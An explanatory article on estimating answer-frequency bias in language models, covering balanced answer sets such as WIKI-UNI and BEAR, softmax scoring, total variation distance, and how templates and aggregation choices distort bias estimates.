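# Estimating answer-frequency bias in language models with balanced answer sets

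## What a balanced answer set shows about a model's preferences

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Researchers can have it answer a question by giving it a fixed list of possible answers and taking the one with the highest probability. That choice depends on what the model has learned about the subject and on any general tendency to favour certain answers whatever the subject. For example, a model might place too many mountains and islands in Europe. *Answer-frequency bias* is a systematic lean towards some answers, measured over a set of questions in which every answer is correct equally often.

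An *answer set* is the fixed list of answers for one kind of question, such as six continents. It is *balanced* when each answer is correct for the same number of questions. The *predicted-answer distribution* is the share of the model's predictions, or of its probability, that each answer receives over the whole question set. If the answer set is balanced, a model that makes no mistakes gives every answer equally often, so any excess of one answer must come from mistakes. "Preference" here means only this kind of statistical tendency.

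Such tendencies can matter when a question leaves something out. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts about taxes, labour protections and public services without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed United States rules in 74.5% of replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of replies to Chinese prompts. An answer based on China's rules would be little help to a Chinese speaker filing taxes in Canada. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had four models write profiles of individuals. The models tended to make them Christian or religiously unaffiliated, with few Hindus, Jews or Muslims in most groups.

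Neither of those experiments has an answer key that fits every user, so it is hard to tell how much of the lean is error. Factual questions are an easier place to start.

### From a fact to a set of scores

A knowledge base such as Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, for example (Uganda, capital, Kampala). The technical literature usually calls the answer the "object". In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned triples like this into a test for language models called LAMA. Later work mostly uses the part of LAMA that covers 41 Wikidata relations, with at most 1,000 facts each.

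Testing a model on a triple requires writing the triple as a sentence. For each relation, Petroni and colleagues wrote a *template*, a sentence with slots for the subject and answer, such as "[S] was born in [O]". They filled in the subject, left the answer blank, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. The model got the fact right if it ranked the correct word first.

Answers can be hard to tally when a model may choose any word in its vocabulary, because they can be different kinds of places or things. For "Bailey Peninsula is located in ___", the larger version of BERT, a 2018 model that learned by filling in blanks, ranked Antarctica first, then Bermuda, Newfoundland, Alaska and Canada, and only Antarctica is a continent. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) instead restricts the choice to a closed list and uses one complete sentence for each candidate. With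 the template "The capital of [X] is [Y]." and the subject "Uganda", four candidate cities give four sentences, and the model's prediction is the sentence with the best score.

The score is the sentence's *log-likelihood*. A model that reads from left to right assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The probability of the sentence is the product of these, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

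log p(sentence) = Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

Probabilities are at most one, so their logarithms are zero or negative, and the sentence with the score nearest zero ranks first. BERT predicts a blank from the context on both sides, so it doesn't provide a left-to-right product of token probabilities. For models like it, Wiland and colleagues blank out each token in turn, along with any later tokens of the same word, and add up the log probabilities to get a "pseudo" log-likelihood.

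*Softmax* then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Raise *e* to the power of each score, and divide each result by the total of all of them:

share of answer i = exp(score i) / Σ exp(score j)

Applied to the scores that Wiland and colleagues give for the Uganda example, this yields:

| Answer in the sentence | Log-likelihood | Share after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala | −6.2 | 65% |
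| Bandar Seri Begawan | −7.1 | 26% |
| Thimphu | −8.4 | 7% |
| Buenos Aires | −9.8 | 2% |

The 65% is Kampala's share of the weight on these four sentences, so adding a fifth city would change it. It does not mean that the model would write "Kampala" 65% of the time if it completed the sentence freely.

Nothing in this procedure separates knowledge of Uganda from the general popularity of a city's name. When the answer comes at the end of the sentence, the gap between two candidates depends on how probable the model makes each name after "The capital of Uganda is", and a name that turns up constantly in the training text may do well there almost regardless of the country. Petroni and colleagues found a correlation that fits this: the larger BERT model was right more often when the answer occurred often in its training text, while the number of mentions of the subject showed no such relationship.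 (That could also mean that the model simply learned more about common things. A correlation of this kind cannot settle it.)

The scoring rule can also introduce bias. Averaging the token scores instead of adding them compensates for the extra negative terms in a long answer's sum, but it can make long words look too probable, because their later pieces are often nearly certain once the first piece is in place. Wiland and colleagues give the example of "souvenir", which can split into "so", "uven" and "ir". The last piece is almost certain given the first two, so it raises the average for the whole word. In their experiments, averaging also tended to give lower accuracy, and they recommend the sum.

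### Why the correct answers need to be balanced

LAMA's answers are badly skewed. "Antarctica" is correct for 72% of its continent questions, and "French" for 60% of its native-language questions. Wiland and colleagues trace the continent figure to random sampling from Wikidata, which has entries for many small islands near the Antarctic coast, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island. A program that always answers "Antarctica" therefore scores 72%, while the smaller version of BERT scores 25.4% with the template that Petroni and colleagues wrote by hand.

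Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed how easily this can look like knowledge. They replaced the hand-written template with one tuned by an optimisation procedure on a separate collection of facts about other subjects, and BERT's score on the continent questions rose from 25.4% to 86.3%. After the same tuning, a network with BERT's architecture and random weights, which contains no facts, scored 72.3%, and every one of its correct answers was the most common one. The rise in BERT's score therefore doesn't by itself show that the new template reached geographical knowledge the old one had missed.

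Zhong and colleagues also split the real BERT's results into facts that a model could predict from the tuning data alone and facts that it could not. For continents, the first group has 705 of the 975 questions, exactly the number whose answer is Antarctica. With the tuned prompt, BERT got 99.9% of these right and 50.7% of the remaining 270. The hand-written template had managed only 3.0% on those 270, so there was some real gain, but the overall score of 86.3% mostly reflects one answer. For Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, the tuned prompt replaced a true answer with a false one. With the hand-written template, BERT answered "Wales", which LAMA marks as wrong because the expected answer is a continent; with the tuned prompt, it answered "Antarctica".

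The problem is most extreme for continents, but it affects the whole test. Always choosing the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0% on average over LAMA's 41 relations, compared with 31.1% for the smaller BERT with hand-written templates. Tests of this kind are still in use. For example, *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), which measures how training a model to follow instructions affects its recall of facts, lists LAMA among its predecessors.

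A skewed answer set inflates accuracy and makes the tally of a model's predictions impossible to interpret. If a model answers "Antarctica" to 72% of LAMA's continent questions, it might be right every time, or it might have a strong bias towards Antarctica that happens to match the skew of the test. Balancing the answer set, so that each answer is correct equally often, removes that match.

### The inference from balance to uniformity

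In a balanced answer set with k answers, each answer is correct for 1/k of the questions, so a model that gets every question right gives each answer 1/k of the time. This even spread is the *uniform reference*. *LM-Pub-Quiz* (Ploner, Wiland and colleagues, 2024) uses it for continent questions and treats a model's departure from it as an estimate of the model's bias.

The bookkeeping behind this is short. Consider one answer, say Europe, among six continents. Predictions of "Europe" are either correct or wrong, and questions whose correct answer is Europe are either caught or missed. The correct predictions and the caught questions are the same thing, so they cancel when one takes the difference:

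share predicted "Europe" − 1/6 = share wrongly answered "Europe" − share where Europe was correct but missed

If the model answers "Europe" more than one sixth of the time, it has given that answer wrongly more often than it has failed to give it when it was correct. Some other continent must then be below one sixth, because the model has missed it more often than it has wrongly given it. An uneven distribution thus shows that the model makes errors and that it errs toward some answers more than others.

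The converse does not hold: errors can cancel, and a model that guesses at random also comes out roughly uniform.

The argument also depends on the answer key. If a question has two acceptable answers and the key lists only one, a model that makes no mistakes can still give some answers more often than others. Wiland and colleagues checked 100 examples from the larger version of their dataset by hand and found that in about 11% of them, more than one of the listed answers was correct. A slight unevenness may therefore reflect the questions more than the model.

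### Measuring the distance from uniform

The simplest measure of how far a distribution lies from the uniform reference is *total variation distance*, or TVD. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Suppose a model faces a balanced set of questions about six continents and answers "Europe" 40% of the time and each of the other five 12% of the time. The uniform share is 1/6, or about 0.167, so Europe's excess is 0.40 − 0.167 = 0.233. Each of the others falls short by about 0.047, for a total shortfall of 0.233. The TVD is half the sum of the excess and the shortfalls, which is 0.233. The sum is halved because it counts the same displacement twice. To make the distribution even, 23.3% of the predictions would have to move from Europe to the other continents. Shantanam (2010) derives the formula in course notes from another definition,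 the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any group of outcomes. That gap is also 0.233 here, with Europe alone as the group.

When TVD is calculated from prediction counts, it is also a lower bound on the error rate. Every surplus prediction of "Europe" is wrong, so the model in the example must have got at least 23.3% of the questions wrong. It may have got many more wrong, since errors that offset each other don't change the counts.

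When the distribution averages softmax shares instead of counting top answers, that floor applies to the average probability the model puts on wrong answers, not to its error rate. For example, a model might give 72% to the correct continent and 28% to Europe for every place outside Europe, and 100% to Europe for every European place. Its top answer is always right. Averaged over the balanced set, Europe receives (1 + 5 × 0.28)/6 = 0.40 and each other continent 0.72/6 = 0.12, the same distribution as before, with the same TVD of 0.233. The model puts an average probability of 23.3% on wrong answers, but its accuracy is 100%. Readers of a chart of answer shares therefore need to know whether it counts top answers or averages softmax shares.

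The maximum TVD depends on the number of possible answers, k. A model that gives the same answer to every question reaches this maximum, 1 − 1/k, which is 0.833 for six continents and 0.75 for four option letters. TVD values from answer sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

Three other measures are common in this work. *Entropy*, H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), measures how spread out a distribution is. It ranges from zero, when one answer has all the weight, to log k, when all k answers have equal weight. *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)), is the average log ratio of P to Q, weighted by P. When Q is uniform, it equals log k − H(P), the gap between the entropy and its maximum. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, which makes it symmetric and always finite.

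Low entropy in the answer shares for a single question is a sign of confidence, and a well-informed model should have it. Wiland and colleagues divide this entropy by its maximum and treat the result as the model's uncertainty. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, had an uncertainty of only 0.08 on a question about the Brazilian Ronaldo, although it gave a 95% share to "Ronaldo represents Portugal." When the shares are averaged over a balanced set, low entropy is instead a sign that the model leans toward some answers.

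The measures also have different scales. With natural logarithms, the 40-and-12 distribution has an entropy of 1.64 against a maximum of 1.79, a Kullback–Leibler divergence from uniform of 0.153 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.034. The Jensen–Shannon divergence looks negligible next to the TVD of 0.233, though both measure the same lean towards Europe.

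## WIKI-UNI: the same predictions on skewed and balanced facts

If a model answers from knowledge of the facts, its mix of answers should change when the mix of facts changes. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested this by building WIKI-UNI, a set of questions about the same relations as LAMA but with balanced answer sets. BERT gave nearly the same mix of answers on both datasets.

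### Building the balanced set

Cao and colleagues started from LAMA's 41 relations and drew 50,000 facts for each from Wikidata. As in LAMA, the answer had to be a single token in the model's vocabulary, because BERT fills a blank with one token. They then grouped each relation's facts by answer and found the median group size. They dropped every group smaller than the median and randomly removed facts from every larger group until it matched the median.

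Suppose the sample for "place of birth" contained only five cities: London with 400 people, Vienna with 60, Lyon with 12, Bergen with 5 and Galway with 2. Bergen and Galway fall below the median of 12, so they are removed. London, Vienna and Lyon keep 12 people each, so each is the correct answer to a third of the questions. WIKI-UNI therefore includes only the more common half of the answers, in equal numbers.

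WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, compared with LAMA's 34,000. Its facts are a new sample from Wikidata, so the subjects differ from LAMA's as well as the answers, which makes some of the results harder to interpret.

### BERT-large on both sets

The main tests used BERT-large and the templates that Petroni and colleagues wrote by hand. The model could again choose any word in its vocabulary. Precision is the share of questions it got right, and all figures are averages over relations.

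| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the commonest correct answer | 22.04% | 1.68% |
| Questions covered by the five commonest correct answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Questions covered by the commonest prediction | 31.09% | 27.12% |
| Questions covered by the five commonest predictions | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| Precision | 30.36% | 16.47% |

Balancing cut the share of the five most common correct answers by 40 percentage points, but the share of the five most common predictions fell by less than 6 points.

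These figures also give a minimum error rate. No five answers are correct for more than 7.78% of WIKI-UNI's questions, so at least 52.18 − 7.78 = 44.4% of the predictions must be wrong. The same subtraction for LAMA gives a minimum of only 9.9%. BERT-large got about 70% of LAMA's questions wrong, but the skewed answers hid most of the evidence that the model's errors leaned towards a few answers.

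For each relation, Cao and colleagues also calculated the Pearson correlation between the share of predictions each answer received on LAMA and its share on WIKI-UNI. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in more than half of the relations, both for hand-written templates and for two kinds of automatically generated ones. With RoBERTa-large, a similar model, it exceeded 0.9 in most relations, and precision fell from 23.65% on LAMA to 13.59% on WIKI-UNI.

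### Why a second set of facts is stronger evidence

On LAMA alone, most of BERT-large's concentration on a few answers could have reflected how often those answers were correct, as with the Antarctica questions. WIKI-UNI keeps the same relations and templates but changes how often each answer is correct. If BERT-large's predictions were based on the facts, their distribution would have changed to match, but it mostly stayed the same.

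Still, a high correlation is compatible with a fair amount of knowledge, because Pearson's coefficient ignores scale. Suppose a model answers "London" to 40% of one set and 10% of another, and spreads the rest evenly over 100 other cities. The two distributions correlate perfectly, but the TVD between them is 0.30. A few very common answers can keep the coefficient high even when the predictions have changed a good deal.

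The subject still affects the answer. A program that gave one fixed answer per relation would average at most 1.68% on WIKI-UNI, and BERT-large scored about ten times that. Cao and colleagues describe its behaviour as "guided guessing", meaning that the template makes a set of answers likely, even when the subject is masked, and the subject moderately influences which of them the model gives.

The amount of influence depends on the relation. In *Selective-LAMA*, Yoshikawa and Okazaki (2023) report that the smaller BERT has nearly the same accuracy on two LAMA relations, 62% for capitals and 65% for the languages people speak. Its five most common predictions make up 8.4% of its answers on capitals and 78.4% on languages, where English alone makes up 38.6%. On capitals, BERT is clearly using the name of the country or region. An average over 41 relations hides this difference.

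The fall in precision is harder to interpret, because WIKI-UNI also uses new subjects. LAMA's facts come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text, while WIKI-UNI's subjects were drawn at random from Wikidata and may be more obscure. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, provide figures that roughly separate the effect of bias from that of the new subjects. They estimated each template's bias towards certain answers from a question with the subject masked, then subtracted it from the model's internal representation. With the smaller BERT and a closed list of candidates, the correction changed precision from 37.1% to 32.4% on LAMA and from 20.0% to 24.2% on WIKI-UNI, so the gap shrank from 17.1 points to 8.2. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the gap shrank from 24.4 points to 16.5. The remaining gap could reflect harder subjects or bias that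 the correction missed.

Cao and colleagues concluded that models like BERT are not reliable knowledge bases. Xu and colleagues think such models could still become useful knowledge bases with a correction like the one they propose. The WIKI-UNI results are stronger evidence about LAMA scores than about how much knowledge the model contains.

### Templates that fit the test

In 2020, researchers raised LAMA scores by replacing hand-written templates with ones mined from text or found by automatic search. Cao and colleagues checked whether the new templates retrieved more knowledge. They masked the subject, recorded the model's answer distribution and calculated its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of LAMA's correct answers. The hand-written templates had an average divergence of 12.27 and a precision of 30.36%, compared with 10.40 and 39.49% for the mined templates and 10.27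 and 40.36% for the searched ones. The groups of templates that matched LAMA's answer distribution more closely with the subject masked also had higher precision.

Three averages are weak evidence of a trend, but some individual cases are striking. For the relation "work location", the hand-written template "x used to work in y" has a precision of 11.01%. The mined template "x was born in y" reaches 40.25%, even though it is about birthplace rather than workplace. Its divergence from LAMA's answers is 2.21, compared with 19.07 for the hand-written one.

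Part of that gain can be explained without bias. "Used to work in" can be followed by words such as "advertising" or "factories", while "was born in" calls for a place. When Cao and colleagues put ten example facts before the original question, the share of predictions that were cities rose by 71 points, so it must have started below 30%. Across all relations, such examples raised precision from 30.36% to 36.23%, mostly because BERT named the right kind of thing more often. Among candidates of the right kind, the correct answer ranked higher in 33% of cases and lower in 31%.

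Xu and colleagues used a closed list of candidates, which removes most of this problem. With the smaller BERT, the tuned templates of Zhong and colleagues beat the hand-written ones by 12.6 points on LAMA but by only 3.1 points on WIKI-UNI. Always giving the model's top answer to a tuned template with the subject left out would score 16.47% on LAMA and 1.72% on WIKI-UNI. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from matching LAMA's answer frequencies more closely.

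The tuning data is one source of this match. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction*, reduced the two most common answers in each relation's tuning data to the frequency of the third. With the subject masked, the entropy of the ten highest-scoring answers rose from 1.75 to 1.92, out of a maximum of 2.30. Precision on LAMA fell from 49.4% to 48.8%.

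Hand-written templates also affect the results. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, wrote at least five templates with the same meaning for each of 32 relations. BERT-large's average precision was 23.45% with the worst template for each relation and 46.73% with the best. For languages spoken, precision ranged from 3.90% to 65.44% depending on the template. A result from one template reflects both the template and the model, so it provides little information about either alone.

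### Recall and guessing in later models

BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, and RoBERTa-large are old and very small by current standards, and Cao and colleagues left GPT-style models to future work. Their percentages therefore don't show how large the bias is in current models. Much of the later research is on the finer question of whether a model that gets a fact right recalled it or made a good guess.

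Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL (2019) gets right and that earlier researchers had treated as known. They judged that the model probably used shortcuts for 510 of them, such as placing a person with a Swedish-sounding name in Sweden, and that 365 were too obscure for it to have memorised. They also asked GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models about invented people and collected more than 8,000 confident answers from each model, even though there was nothing to recall. They counted an answer as confident if it ranked in the top three for at least five paraphrases. Their filters can show only that a shortcut was available, and they acknowledge that the filters miss some shortcuts.

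They then disrupted the model's representation of the subject and restored one part of the network at a time to see which parts brought the answer back. Middle layers at the end of the subject's name mattered most for recalled facts, while late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesses. A mixture in which two thirds of the cases were guesses or shortcuts still showed the recall pattern overall, so an average over correct answers can easily hide guessing.

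A balanced answer set does not catch all of this, because a model that assigns every Italian-sounding name to Rome and every French-sounding name to Paris can still produce a perfectly even tally. Zhong and colleagues found that a simple classifier that counts words in the subject's name answered 59.6% of LAMA's "member of" questions correctly, compared with 2.2% for always choosing the most common answer in its training data. The classifier had learned, for instance, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

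Changing the wrong options is one way to expose these shortcuts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested small English–Persian models on 500 facts, each with five candidate answers. The main test model had seen no Persian sentences about the subjects. When the wrong options were drawn at random from the same relation, its accuracy was 67.4% in English and 42.4% in Persian. When they were close to the truth, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian person, accuracy fell to 51.6% in English and 32.4% in Persian. Closer options would also be harder for a model with partial knowledge, so guesswork may not explain the whole drop.

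Missing knowledge is less often the problem in much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce 2,150 facts in their original Wikipedia context and then answer differently worded questions about them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 reproduced 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models could not recall directly. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. A model could therefore give a more common answer even when it has stored the right one.

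It is less clear whether models choose wrong options because they are well known. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) varied the popularity of the wrong options, measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with randomly chosen wrong options, 58.7% when all of them were more popular than the correct answer, and 67.3% when all were less popular. Llama 3 8B's accuracy hardly changed, at 44.9%, 45.5% and 44.9%. The paper's headline correlation of −0.89 between being correct and choosing a popular option is weaker evidence, because it comes from the condition where the correct option is always the least popular, so choosing a more popular one is always wrong.

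*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Models made fewer errors on questions about scientists when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, with one Claude configuration's error rate falling from 34.19% to 17.40%. The errors instead followed associations between particular people and particular institutions, awards or fields. Such a bias can differ between relations, as BERT's did between capitals and languages, and a single ranking of names by fame would not capture it.

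## Continents in the BEAR dataset: averaging answers over subjects and templates

A model's answer-frequency bias may differ between relations, so it makes sense to measure it one relation at a time. This requires a dataset in which every relation has balanced answers and enough questions. WIKI-UNI has balanced answers, but Wiland and colleagues point out that seven of its 41 relations contain more than half of its questions. Their dataset, BEAR, has 7,731 questions spread fairly evenly over 60 relations. One relation links places to their continents and provides a small, clear example of how to estimate answer-frequency bias from facts.

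### How BEAR balances its answers

Wiland and colleagues began with 234 Wikidata relations from the earlier KAMEL dataset and discarded two thirds of them, including relations whose facts change quickly, such as where a person lives, and relations for which Wikidata often lists only some of the right answers, such as what an object is made of. They also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer (the "Apple Watch" is made by Apple) and used GPT-4 to flag answers of the wrong kind, such as a job title in a list of heads of government.

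They then sampled the remaining facts so that, within each relation, every answer is correct for the same number of subjects, which gave a large dataset of 40,916 questions. BEAR is a smaller version with about 150 questions for a typical relation and at most 25 possible answers. To make it, they excluded anything whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023, and favoured the most-viewed subjects among the rest. The equal quotas and the page-view rule should prevent anything like LAMA's surplus of obscure Antarctic islands.

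This describes 46 of the 60 relations. The other 14, such as countries and their capitals, pair each answer with exactly one subject, and each has 60 questions and 60 possible answers. They are also balanced, but poorly suited to counting predictions. A program that picked one of the 60 answers at random for each question would leave about 36% of the answers unused, so its predictions would have a TVD of about 0.36 from uniform by chance alone. With six answers and 150 questions, random guessing gives an average TVD of about 0.07.

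A model's training text may not cover popular subjects well. *Under the Influence* (2026), which uses BEAR to evaluate methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data, found that the subject and answer occurred together more than ten times in one training corpus for only 601 of the 7,731 facts. A model trained on that corpus would have to guess most of the answers in BEAR, and a general bias toward certain answers can affect guesses the most.

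### The continent experiment

The six possible answers for continents are Africa, Antarctica, Asia, Europe, North America and South America, so the uniform reference is 1/6. Oceania is not an option. Ploner and colleagues tested three models on this relation: RoBERTa-base, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. RoBERTa-base is a *masked* model, trained to fill in blanks as BERT was. The other two are *causal* models, which process text from left to right.

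Their procedure has five steps:

1. Take one place and one template, and write six complete sentences that differ only in the continent. For Uganda, these might be "Uganda is located in Africa", "Uganda is located in Asia" and so on.
2. Score each sentence by its log-likelihood, or by its pseudo-log-likelihood for RoBERTa-base.
3. Apply softmax to turn the six scores into shares.
4. Average each continent's share over all the places.
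5. Repeat this for BEAR's other two templates, average the three results, and compare them with 1/6.

For one template t and N places, step 4 is

average share of continent a = (1/N) Σ share(a | place, t)

Only this average should be flat, not the shares for any one place.

| Model | Accuracy on continents | Accuracy on all of BEAR | Leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base (2019) | 45% | 16.4% | South America, Antarctica |
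| GPT-2 (2019) | 62% | 13.5% | Europe |
| Mistral-7B (2023) | 98% | 65.4% | Europe, but much closer to uniform |

The continent relation is far easier than the rest of BEAR, partly because it has only six possible answers. RoBERTa-base does slightly better than GPT-2 overall but scores 17 points lower on this relation, so its accuracy and its bias toward particular answers here are not good guides to its behaviour elsewhere.

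Ploner and colleagues published the average shares as a bar chart, without a table of values, a TVD or a significance test, so the directions of the leans are clearer than their sizes. Lines on the chart mark the full range of results over the three templates. They aren't confidence intervals and don't indicate how much the bars would move with a different sample of places.

One relation and three old models are enough to illustrate the method, but they are weak evidence about language models in general. It is also unclear which places account for GPT-2's extra "Europe" answers. The model might give this answer too often for places of every kind, or mostly for places in western Asia. A table of correct continents against predicted ones would help distinguish these possibilities. Ploner and colleagues also tried generic subjects such as "the region", which more directly measures a model's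 preference when no specific place is named.

Mistral's accuracy limits how uneven its top answers can be. The TVD of top-answer counts cannot exceed the error rate, so it is at most 0.02 for Mistral, 0.38 for GPT-2 and 0.55 for RoBERTa-base. The chart shows averages of softmax shares, which do not have this limit.

### Averaging probabilities or counting top answers

There are two ways to combine a model's answers over subjects. *Soft aggregation* averages the softmax shares, as Ploner and colleagues did. *Hard aggregation* takes the top answer for each subject and counts how often each one occurs. They can give very different results, even for the same predictions:

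| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Subject 2 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Subject 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Soft: average share | 0.45 | 0.317 | 0.233 |
| Hard: share of top answers | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The uniform share is 1/3. The soft distribution has a TVD of 0.45 − 0.333 = 0.117, which looks like a mild bias. The hard distribution has a TVD of 1 − 0.333 = 0.667, the maximum for three answers.

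Soft aggregation gives the mix of answers expected if each answer were drawn at random according to the model's probability shares. Hard aggregation gives the mix that results from always taking the top answer. In the continent experiment, the bar chart uses soft aggregation, while BEAR's accuracy is based on top answers, so the two reflect different ways of choosing an answer.

Suppose that A, B and C are the correct answers for subjects 1, 2 and 3. The shares then show that the model responds to the subject. B gets 0.40 where it is correct and at most 0.30 elsewhere, and C gets 0.35 where it is correct and at most 0.20 elsewhere. The hard count doesn't reflect this, because the lean towards A is just large enough to make A the top answer every time. A program that ignored the question and always answered A would get the same count. The soft average has the opposite weakness, since a TVD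 of 0.117 doesn't show that the lean determines every top answer.

The soft TVD can also be the larger of the two, as it is for the model that always ranks the right continent first but gives Europe a 28% probability whenever the right answer is another continent, so both are worth reporting.

In a related statistical problem called quantification, a classifier is used to estimate how common each class is in a collection. Hard aggregation is known there as "classify and count", and soft aggregation as "probabilistic classify and count". *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) describes both as simplistic because their estimates are biased towards the class distribution of the classifier's training data. This bias is a nuisance in quantification, where the true shares are unknown, but we can measure it with a balanced answer set because we know the true shares.

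Some methods correct the count using the classifier's rates of true and false positives, as *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) explains. The same rates show how a lean arises in a balanced set with k answers:

share predicted "Europe" = (1/k) × share of European places the model gets right + (1 − 1/k) × share of other places it calls European

If a model gets 90% of European places right and calls 10% of all other places European, Europe's predicted share is 15% + 8.3% = 23.3%, compared with a fair share of 16.7%. With 25 possible answers instead of six, the same two rates give one answer 13.2% of the predictions, more than three times its fair share of 4%, because there are more questions on which the model can wrongly choose that answer. The same error rate can therefore look much worse in some BEAR relations than in others.

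### Why each template needs its own result

Averaging over templates can hide a bias completely. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a model's average shares are (0.6, 0.4) with one template and (0.4, 0.6) with another. Each pair of shares has a TVD of 0.1 from uniform. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has a TVD of zero, although anyone who used either template alone would get biased answers.

The TVD of an average is never larger than the average of the TVDs, so pooling templates can reduce the apparent bias but cannot increase it.

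The choice of template can make a large difference in BEAR. Wiland and colleagues tested the smaller BERT on which country a city is the capital of. It got 63% right with "[X] is the capital of [Y]" and 65% with "[X] serves as the capital of [Y]", but only 20% with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]". A few countries have their government outside the capital, but not nearly enough to explain the drop, and Llama 2 models didn't show it. The problem is hard to see in BERT's score on the whole dataset, which is 18.4% with a standard error of 0.4 points over the three templates.

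Users can easily test only one template by accident. LM-Pub-Quiz, the software that Ploner and colleagues released, uses a single template per evaluation and defaults to the first, according to its *Evaluator Classes* documentation. In the example on the LM-Pub-Quiz project page, GPT-2 scores 15.0% with the first template and averages 13.5% across all three.

Averaging over templates is useful for other purposes. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) extended BEAR to five templates per relation and checked how well models' confidence matched their accuracy. They sorted predictions into 20 equal groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. For RoBERTa-base, the gap was 0.482 with a single template and 0.165 when they averaged confidence over the five templates, counting a template's confidence as zero if it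 gave a different answer. Disagreement between templates is a good reason to trust an individual answer less, but in a study of bias it is itself a result, and averaging discards it.

The order of the steps also matters in hard aggregation. Suppose that three templates give Europe shares of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 for some place, and Asia gets the rest. Two of the three templates put Asia first, but averaging the shares before choosing the top answer puts Europe first, with 0.567. Counting the top answer separately for each template avoids this reversal.

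A useful report would therefore give, for each template, its exact wording, the accuracy, each answer's average share and its share of top answers, and the TVD for both distributions. It could then compare the average TVD across templates with the TVD of the pooled distribution. If these are 0.10 and 0.09, the templates bias the model towards much the same answers. If they are 0.10 and 0.01, the biases mostly cancel and probably depend on the wording. The highest and lowest shares for each continent, as in the chart by Ploner and colleagues, are not enough to distinguish these cases, because the highest values for Europe and Asia may come from different templates. Reporting these details takes little extra work once all the templates have been run, since the software saves individual predictions by default.

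### Summed scores, mean scores and the length of a name

The scoring rule affects which answer ranks first and how large the soft bias looks. Summing token log-probabilities tends to favour short answers, while averaging them can overrate long ones. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* explains that the average also depends on how each model splits words into tokens, so two models that assign the same probability to every sentence can have different mean scores.

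This matters even for a simple answer set because the continent names differ in length. Suppose the words before the answer make up six tokens with a total log-likelihood of −18. "Europe" is one token and adds −2.0. "North America" is two tokens. "North" adds −2.3, and "America" adds −0.3 because it is likely after "North".

| | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | −20.0 | −2.86 |
| North America | −20.6 | −2.58 |
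| Share of the preferred answer | Europe, 65% | North America, 57% |

The mean favours North America because the second word is easy to predict, which raises the average. A study that used means could therefore find a bias towards two-word continents that a study of the same model using sums would not.

Means also flatten the softmax shares, even if all the answers have the same length. If every sentence for the three subjects in the earlier table has eight tokens, switching from sums to means divides every score by eight. The order of the answers stays the same for each subject, so the hard TVD is still 0.667, but the soft TVD falls from 0.117 to 0.015. Kissling and colleagues found strong flattening in practice. With mean scores over the whole sentence, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model never gave its top answer a share above 0.5. A nearly uniform chart made with mean scores is therefore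 weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

Another option is to score only the answer's tokens. For a causal model, this makes little difference if the answer comes at the end of the sentence, because everything before it is the same for all candidates. But when the answer comes first, as in "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", the model assigns a probability to the country before the city appears. The answer-only scores are therefore identical for every city, and the top answer never changes. Scoring the whole sentence fixes this, because the probabilities of the later tokens reflect how well the city fits the country. Wiland and colleagues found that answer-only scoring significantly lowered accuracy on BEAR.

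EleutherAI also describes a rule that takes an answer's log-probability with the prompt and subtracts its log-probability without the prompt. The difference measures how much the prompt raises the answer's probability, so common names lose some of their advantage. This correction may well improve accuracy, but it also removes part of the bias that a balanced answer set is supposed to measure. Results with and without the correction should be kept separate.

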